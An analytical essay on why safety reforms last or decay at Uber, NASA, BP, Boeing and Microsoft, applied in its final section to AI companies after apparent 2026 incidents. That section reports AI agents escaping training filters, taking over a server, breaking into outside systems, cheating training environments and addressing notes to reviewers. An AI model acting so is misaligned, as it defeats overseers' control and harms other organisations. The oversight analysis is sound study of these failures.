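On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television programme on a phone. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and the operators weren't properly trained.

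The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but traced Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators to an "inadequate safety culture".

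Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh nine months later. By then it had put two operators back in each car and installed cameras to check that they were paying attention. It removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. It also hired safety specialists, gave staff a way to report concerns anonymously, appointed outside advisers and later published the outline of a safety case. The board wrote approvingly of many of these changes and recommended that Uber finish building its safety management system.

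Uber chose most of the reforms itself. Arizona had suspended its permission to test, and Pennsylvania had to authorise the restart, but the board can only make recommendations. Fear that a second death might end the programme was probably a stronger incentive than pressure from the states or the board.

There is little evidence that the reforms worked. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software, the simulated car began braking about four seconds before the impact. This showed that Uber had fixed the fault that killed Herzberg, but not that it would have found the next one. Death rates couldn't show whether the reforms worked either, because measuring them takes too many miles. American drivers kill about one person every 90 million miles, so Uber's cars would have had to drive some 270 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they were no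 worse than human drivers. They had driven about three million before the crash. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, before anyone could find out whether the unit would keep its new habits under a tight deadline.

### What the successes share

Features common to successful reforms may not have caused their success, because failed reforms may have had them too. But some of these features recur across very different organisations, and the experiments support a few of them.

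In the best-documented reforms, someone not responsible for the schedule could withhold something the people doing the work needed. A submarine couldn't dive to its full depth without a certificate, and a power company needed INPO membership to get the industry's insurance. Siemens had to satisfy a monitor who reported to prosecutors. Zohar's supervisors faced a much milder form of this, since their own managers saw the figures every week. Uber had the least outside enforcement of the four and also has the weakest evidence of lasting change.

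Reformers also asked for things they could check. SUBSAFE demanded test records, Siemens took control of bank accounts, and the Michigan units went through a list of five procedures. None of these reforms depended on asking people to value safety more. If Schein was right about how assumptions form, the attitudes may have followed, because people who spend years following a procedure that works may come to believe in it.

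Senior people also had something to lose. Chief executives heard their plants' grades in front of their peers, and Löscher replaced most of the top managers at Siemens. In the English hospitals, by contrast, the pressure came from a distant government agency, and many staff did little new in response.

Finally, checking has to continue for as long as the hazard does. The Navy still audits its submarines six decades after the Thresher sank. INPO and the government both inspected Davis-Besse, but its managers stopped asking where the rust was coming from.

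## Organisations whose failures returned

NASA, BP, Boeing and Microsoft each promised to change after a public failure, made real changes, and then had another failure that investigators found similar to the first. The second failure came about two decades later at NASA and Microsoft, and about five years later at BP and Boeing.

### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA managers, and that the senior officials who approved the launch never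 heard about the objection. NASA's safety staff took no part in the discussion.

Diane Vaughan began her study of the launch by assuming that managers had broken the rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed them. The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, it eroded one. Vaughan found that engineers and managers responded to such damage in the same way over and over:

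1. They found signs of danger in a booster that had come back from a flight.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence, often with new tests and calculations.
4. They formally accepted the risk, because the evidence suggested that the joint would still work.
5. They launched the next shuttle.

When that shuttle came home safely, managers had another reason to accept damage of the same kind. This process is called normalisation of deviance. Each decision departs only slightly from the one before and comes with an analysis to support it, so nobody has to decide to be reckless. In 1985, after gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup, managers formally restricted launches and then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

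Thiokol's engineers suspected that cold made the damage worse, but they couldn't prove it that night. People had looked mainly at the flights with damage, some of them in warm weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission knew what to look for, but anyone at NASA could have made the same comparison before the launch.

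NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and heaters, and created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. During the 1990s the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA handed much of the daily work to a contractor. The safety staff came to rely on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

Meanwhile, engineers were getting used to another kind of damage. Under the shuttle's design rules, nothing was supposed to fall off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter, but insulating foam came loose on the first flight and kept doing so. Investigators later found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. By October 2002, NASA was treating foam damage as a maintenance problem. That month a large piece hit a booster, and managers let the next two launches go ahead before the investigation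 was finished.

The second of those launches was Columbia's, on 16 January 2003, when foam struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It found that managers were under pressure to finish a section of the space station by February 2004, and that they had again expected engineers to prove there was a danger. The board wanted a technical authority independent of the programme's schedule and budget, and cited the Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a model.

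The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. That's weak evidence of reform, because at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had a 67% chance of the same result.

### BP from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which erupted from an old vent stack and exploded. Fifteen people died, all of them contractors in or near temporary trailers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed years of cost-cutting and managers who had focused on preventing personal injuries rather than major accidents such as explosions.

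Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and cuts, while process safety means keeping dangerous liquids and gases inside the equipment. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken its low injury rates for a sign of good process safety. BP also had evidence to the contrary, since three major accidents at Texas City had killed three people in 2004 alone.

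BP accepted all of the panel's recommendations, including an outside monitor for five years. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive in 2007, promised to focus on safety "like a laser". But the panel had examined only BP's five American refineries, and even there the repairs were slow. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million, mostly for failing to fix hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP contested the fine and later settled for less.

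On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. A few hours before the explosion, people on the rig had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed.

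A presidential commission found in 2011 that BP and its contractors had made several decisions that saved time but increased risk, and had no good system for weighing the two. The Chemical Safety Board later found that BP and Transocean had again focused too much on personal injuries. But the commission thought the problems were industry-wide, so the blowout doesn't show that BP was unusually careless. BP may not have had much reform to decay, because the lessons of Texas City had barely reached the people who drilled wells.

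### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the program. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar program had worked well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that the company didn't explain to pilots.

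A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that production and cost pressures had contributed to the crashes and that Boeing had concealed important information. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of surveyed Boeing employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure.

Boeing replaced its chief executive, formed a safety committee on its board, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and expanded a channel for reporting concerns. In 2021 it paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair without recording the removal, and had put it back without its four bolts. The only member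 of the door team who had opened such a panel before was on holiday at the time. The agency blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

The following month, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes published its report. After reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and holding over 250 interviews, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees didn't understand the new safety procedures or were unsure how to report a problem, and some of the engineers who acted for the regulator could still face retaliation. The panel had gathered most of its evidence before the accident, so hindsight is less of a worry than with most inquiries.

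Many of Boeing's reforms had concerned how it designed aircraft, but the second failure came from the factory. In June 2018, before either crash, a senior manager named Ed Pierson had urged Boeing to stop the 737 production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, and Boeing didn't stop it.

Boeing began 2026 under slightly looser supervision. In autumn 2025 the regulator raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month and again allowed Boeing's staff to issue some of the final safety certificates. In November a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company, which prosecutors had reopened after finding that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement. The looser rules will test Boeing's reforms better than the strict ones did, because the company now has more freedom to rush production.

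### Microsoft's first security reform

Microsoft is the most like an AI company of the four, since it makes software and has to defend it against intelligent attackers. In 2001 Code Red and Nimda, two programs that spread between computers by themselves, infected machines running Microsoft's web server and made some customers reconsider using it. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), security engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining software flaws to Bill Gates, the company's founder.

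In a memo on 15 January 2002, Gates told all full-time Microsoft staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with some mockery, because Gates's example of good work was a change to the email program Outlook that Microsoft had taken years to make. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) welcomed the goal but warned that Microsoft would have to earn people's trust.

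Microsoft planned for 7,000 programmers to halt development in February 2002 for security training, according to a slide from USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) describes a month-long course during which development of Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped.

Microsoft then turned the emergency into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* dates its launch to July 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain what a product team had to do at each stage:

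- **Planning:** get an adviser from the central security team.
- **Design:** write a threat model for each component.
- **Coding:** scan the code with automated tools and feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks.
- **Testing:** spend a period looking only for security flaws, including in old code.
- **Release:** pass a final review by the central team, two to six months before the software is finished.

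If the final review found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to fix them and also correct the stage that had let them through. Microsoft's security staff thought threat modelling was the most valuable step. They thought little of relying on testers to break into a finished product, which at best shows that the earlier steps have failed.

The early results were good. According to Microsoft, it issued 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in the product's first 320 days, but nine for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports that the company's bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004.

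Microsoft decided what went into a bulletin, and one bulletin could cover several flaws. In 2003 it began releasing fixes once a month, which may have reduced the number of bulletins without reducing the number of flaws. Lipner and Howard said it was too early to claim success. Their best evidence is the web server in Windows Server 2003, the successor to the one the worms had attacked. It needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default.

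;login:'s *Musings* (2020) says of the 2002 halt, "It didn't work", because customers still had to install patches all the time. That is fair given Gates's hope that customers would eventually never worry about security, but it's too harsh when compared with the situation in 2001, and *Musings* itself acknowledges that the worms slowed down. James Forshaw, a researcher who has spent two decades looking for flaws in Windows, thinks they are harder to find than they used to be, but that there are more places to look.

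### How Microsoft's reform fell behind

The Lifecycle suited software that Microsoft finished, sold and left customers to run. In the cloud, Microsoft runs the software itself, so attackers can also target its employees, its networks and the keys that protect everyone's accounts. A final code review won't catch an old key that nobody has retired.

Microsoft's leaders knew that the process was out of date. Scott Charney, who ran the central Trustworthy Computing group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that security processes built for boxed products on a three-year cycle were no longer enough. That September Microsoft moved the group into its cloud division. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) describes the move as effectively a closure and reports that an undisclosed number of the group's staff lost their jobs. Charney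 replied that he had designed the change himself, that it did not reflect a loss of commitment, and that the group would still run the Lifecycle for the whole company.

The move put people who had worked outside the product divisions under the division whose cloud services Microsoft most wanted to sell, though nobody has shown that this caused what followed.

Two years later an engineer, Andrew Harris, found a weakness in a widely used Microsoft product. ProPublica reported that he repeatedly tried to get it fixed and the company rebuffed him at every step. Harris left in August 2020. Within months, officials discovered that Russian hackers had used the weakness to take data from federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack. In WBUR's *Microsoft cybersecurity whistleblower says the company ignored warnings about SolarWinds hack* (2024), Harris says that Microsoft didn't act because it feared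 jeopardising its business. If he is right, staff put the business ahead of security, the opposite of what Gates had told them to do.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, found that the hackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft's systems use such keys to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

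Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large outage. It did not prioritise building an automatic system, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. Gates's memo had promised customers that Microsoft's services would be both available and secure, but after the outage the company protected availability at the expense of security.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written itself and a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key and still doesn't know which is right. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realised it had no evidence for an essential part. It told the review board in November but didn't correct the public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

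The board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo. This verdict is more convincing than most verdicts about culture because Microsoft couldn't blame the state of technology at the time. Other cloud companies had rebuilt their systems after hackers attacked Google and others in 2009, and they had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

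### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new reform, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the review was under way. Two months later it disclosed that Russian hackers had got into its executives' email. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent staff a memo much like Gates's, telling them to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. A radio presenter notes in WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses* that Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

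From July 2024, the new initiative made a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses depend on their security work. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reports that every employee also has a security priority tied to performance reviews. Microsoft appointed deputy security chiefs across its divisions.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts its security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Paul Thurrott, who has written about Microsoft for decades, rejected that claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* because this time the company hadn't halted development of its main products, though he thought the effort seemed sincere. The review board had told Microsoft to consider putting new features second until security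 improved, but Thurrott wrote that the company was in a "mad rush" to add AI to everything.

The latest results come from two Microsoft pages published in July 2026. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the company says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and 12 have made significant progress. In April 2025 the initiative had 28 objectives, so if the number is unchanged, ten have made less progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds these figures:

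- 99.97% of the company's pairs of users and devices have a form of login that resists phishing.
- It has removed 1.4 million unused apps.
- It has cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.
- More than 99% of full-time employees have completed the mandatory training.

Removing unused apps is a lasting gain, because attackers can't break into a deleted app. The percentages are less informative. If Microsoft had 200,000 user-device pairs, 0.03% would still leave 60 for an attacker to try. The training figures show only that people attended a course. None of the four figures shows whether an engineer who raised a warning like Harris's would now get a better response. Microsoft could publish evidence on this, such as how often it has delayed a product because of an employee's security concern.

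Outside evidence is mixed. Joyce (2024), a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft work significantly to improve its foundations. But in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, using a weakness that Microsoft's first patch had not fully closed. The board can't follow up, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025.

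### Why the failures returned

| | Time between failures | What the first reform covered | Where the second failure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 17 years | The booster joint and a new safety office | Foam from the fuel tank |
| BP | 5 years | American refineries | An offshore well |
| Boeing | Just under 5 years | Mostly the design of aircraft | The factory |
| Microsoft | About 22 years | Software before its release | A cloud service in daily use |

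Each of the four organisations repaired what had broken and then failed somewhere else, never in quite the same technical way. This is what one would expect if the repairs were good but the habits behind the first failure had survived.

The short and long intervals between failures probably have different explanations. People at BP and Boeing had little time to forget, and the reforms seem not to have reached the part of the company that failed next. At NASA and Microsoft the reforms did take hold for a while. So in the first few years after a failure, a board should mainly check whether the reform has reached every department, including those not involved in the accident. Later it should check whether the reform still fits the work.

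All four organisations were under schedule or cost pressure, NASA from its space station deadline, BP from its late and expensive well, Boeing from its production line and Microsoft from its fear of losing business. It is hard to know how much this pressure explains their repeated failures, because organisations that didn't fail again had deadlines too. The power companies in INPO, for example, improved even though they lose money every day a reactor is shut down.

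A clearer difference between these cases and the successes is that safety and security staff lost their independent authority. NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for money, some Boeing engineers could face retaliation for the checks they made for the regulator, and Microsoft moved its central security group into a product division. After the Gulf disaster, BP created a central safety department with the power to intervene in any BP operation, which suggests that its new leaders also blamed a lack of independent authority.

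Misleading measures mattered most at BP, where managers watched injury rates while process safety was poor. Microsoft's bulletins had a similar weakness. They counted flaws in products that customers installed but did not measure how well the company guarded its own keys. NASA treated each safe landing as evidence that foam was harmless. It is especially tempting for an organisation to keep relying on a measure that worked for the last hazard, because that measure keeps improving.

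Forgetting is the cause with the least evidence. NASA did lose many experienced people in the 1990s, and Boeing's door team had only one person who knew the job. But Vaughan had published her book on Challenger seven years before Columbia, and everyone at NASA knew the story, though they remembered it as one about O-rings. SUBSAFE doesn't rely on memory alone, because its requirement for test records works even if nobody notices that a new danger resembles an old one.

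This section covers these four organisations only because they failed twice. Others may have weakened their safety departments in the same way and avoided a second failure by luck.

### Whether culture is the right thing to blame

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argued that talk of safety culture often hides what went wrong. In her view, people who use the term usually end up discussing the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and leave out the conflicting interests and unequal power within the organisation. If an inquiry blames "the culture", everyone shares the fault, and nobody has to ask who cut the budget or who gained from the schedule.

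The cases give her some support. The White House, Congress and NASA's leaders chose to spend less on the shuttle programme. The review of Microsoft describes the decision to stop replacing keys as a sign of a poor culture, but its conclusions don't identify who made that decision. A company accused of having a bad culture can respond with a training course, which costs far less than giving somebody the power to delay its products.

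One reply to Silbey is that the better inquiries do discuss power and money. The Columbia board devoted much of its report to budgets and deadlines, and its main remedy was to move authority away from the people responsible for the schedule. Andrew Hopkins, who had disputed Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, went further in *Organising for Safety* (2019), arguing that an organisation's structure creates its culture, so a company that wants a different culture should change who reports to whom and what it pays them for. His argument accepts most of Silbey's criticism but keeps the word "culture".

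Another reply is that power and money don't explain enough. Vaughan found engineers who honestly believed the joint was safe, partly because they had approved it so many times. When Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, stopped replacing its keys, it could easily have afforded the automatic system that its competitors had. To explain why nobody insisted on building one, we need to know what people there had come to regard as normal as well as who controlled the budget.

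Silbey's objection is still a good way to test an apology. When an AI company blames its culture, outsiders can ask which decisions it means, who made them, and what those people would have to give up to decide differently next time.

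## Judging whether AI companies have changed since the incidents of 2026

Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, announced new controls and let outside assessors in. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some of it describes things they did before July. The reforms at other organisations suggest five questions to ask:

1. Has the company stopped work when stopping was expensive?
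2. Has it moved money and staff to safety?
3. Can its employees object without risking their jobs?
4. Can outsiders check what it says?
5. Has it kept to the change when the change conflicted with making money?

### Stopping work

OpenAI has paused training twice since the attack. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

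On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

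This is a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Stopping for two weeks was a real but modest sacrifice, roughly an eighth of the time between the major launches David Robinson oversaw, which came about every three and a half months. The September escape came only 23 days after OpenAI let its largest run go ahead, which suggests that the company had resumed training before its restrictions were good enough. No outsider has published a check of what OpenAI stopped or for how long.

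Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's own pauses. Anthropic had stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its own tests too. It also switched off its riskier training environments, the sets of tasks and rewards on which a model practises, for several weeks. By the end of August the tests had restarted, but some environments were still off, awaiting manual review.

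Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to confirm beforehand that every task can be solved, and to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of telling them they have no access. These rules address known causes of the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, Anthropic had stopped work and accepted similar losses before it knew about any break-ins. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These decisions are to Anthropic's credit, but they show that the company could already stop work, not that it has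 changed since.

Anthropic also admits that human reviewers dismissed some of its monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they let the hacking test continue.

### Money and staff

OpenAI has promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated environments for testing them. It says it is "investing significantly more" in intervening quickly when models misbehave, the L.A. Times reports. Its action plan of 26 August also included the new rules for passing on warnings and stopping runs.

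OpenAI hasn't said how large the investment is, so nobody can check it. Since July it has also reorganised its Preparedness work, dismissed three safety researchers and lost Robinson. It could be spending more on safety overall despite losing experienced people, but it would have to publish headcounts and computing budgets to show this.

Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams paused work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

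This effort began in April and most teams had met their criteria by early summer, so it was not a response to the incidents. It did leave lasting improvements. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to model weights. But Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and its models broke into other people's systems during evaluations. BP had the same problem when it repaired its refineries and then had a blowout at an offshore well.

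Anthropic has some evidence that fixing its training environments was worth the money. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and none of the ordinary models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and another language model simulated the results of the models' actions, so outside researchers should try to repeat it.

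### Whether employees can object

OpenAI's written policy gives good protection to employees who raise concerns. The company prohibits retaliation against them, has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, and recognises their right to go to government agencies, including the California Attorney General. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company has published. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed the policy with OpenAI.

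All of this existed before July, and the three warnings still led to no action. The design is also flawed, because Security is one of the teams that handle employees' reports of possible violations of law or policy, and the security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. An employee who wants to report a problem with an outside collaboration could reasonably worry about who will read the report.

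The dismissals are the main evidence against OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". All three had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI disputes their account.

Their letter also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that many people there were willing to put their names to a call their employer might not like. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone to a particular launch.

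At Anthropic, some senior leaders and many employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. The company also has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though AIWI considered this reporting policy less comprehensive than OpenAI's. Neither fact shows what happens to a junior engineer who delays a model. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher best known for criticising the company, made his criticism public when he resigned in September.

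### Whether outsiders can check

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded assessors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies have kept these promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was the first outside evaluator to get employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment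 risks.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published detailed terms, which look much narrower beside METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
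| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | OpenAI approves contacts in advance | OpenAI approves contacts in advance |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
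| If the company withholds something | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions | Transluce will list the requests OpenAI declined |

METR, the third assessor, is to assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR proposed. A second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

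Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes two limits on what assessors can learn about OpenAI's culture. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee therefore couldn't tell Apollo that managers had ignored a warning without OpenAI knowing they were talking. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, also said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An assessor would look there to find out why people let the test continue on 27 June.

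OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

That reply is partly fair. Giving outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets is new, and OpenAI is right to worry about leaks. For some questions, its assessors may see more than METR does at Anthropic, because OpenAI offers them source code where an assessment needs it. But Altman's promise was about access, and OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to keep it, as Anthropic had shown a month earlier by giving METR much wider access.

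*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI can approve members of the assessors' teams and set different terms for each. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) But Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want to do. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain the limits of its work publicly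 was essential to the deal.

Zvi's objection is more serious. He welcomed the pilots but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine the models and the tests, while California's accusation concerns managers' decisions.

Anthropic's arrangement has problems too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because the assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

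In October Anthropic said it could demand only narrowly defined redactions, but METR wrote that for that report Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The assessment may have used different terms from the wider programme. If it didn't, Anthropic can redact more than its October statement suggested.

Outsiders could already check some of Anthropic's claims before the incidents. In May, METR (2026) published its view that one section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had therefore shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public, and the new arrangement mainly gives it more material to review.

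More access doesn't help much if the assessors can't get through the material. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, later said that the analysis his team had delegated to AI agents was often wrong or overconfident. Six people at Anthropic, with no announced end date, may do better than that smaller team did in a few days.

The incidents still need more outside scrutiny. Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR review its break-ins independently, but METR's November report was about a different subject.

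### When safety conflicts with money

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will give up revenue for safety. Still, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the news, so it already had a new flagship to sell. It might also have lost customers by releasing a model that ignored its limits. A harder test would be a model that customers love and only the safety staff distrust. OpenAI is reportedly preparing for a public share sale, so it may face that test soon.

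Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run is longer than OpenAI's August pause. The delay also came in the same month as Anthropic's share sale, when new shareholders might have objected. But the shares rose on the news, so we don't know what Anthropic would do if a delay made them fall.

Anthropic's culture may be under strain. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 employees and has to answer to public shareholders. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

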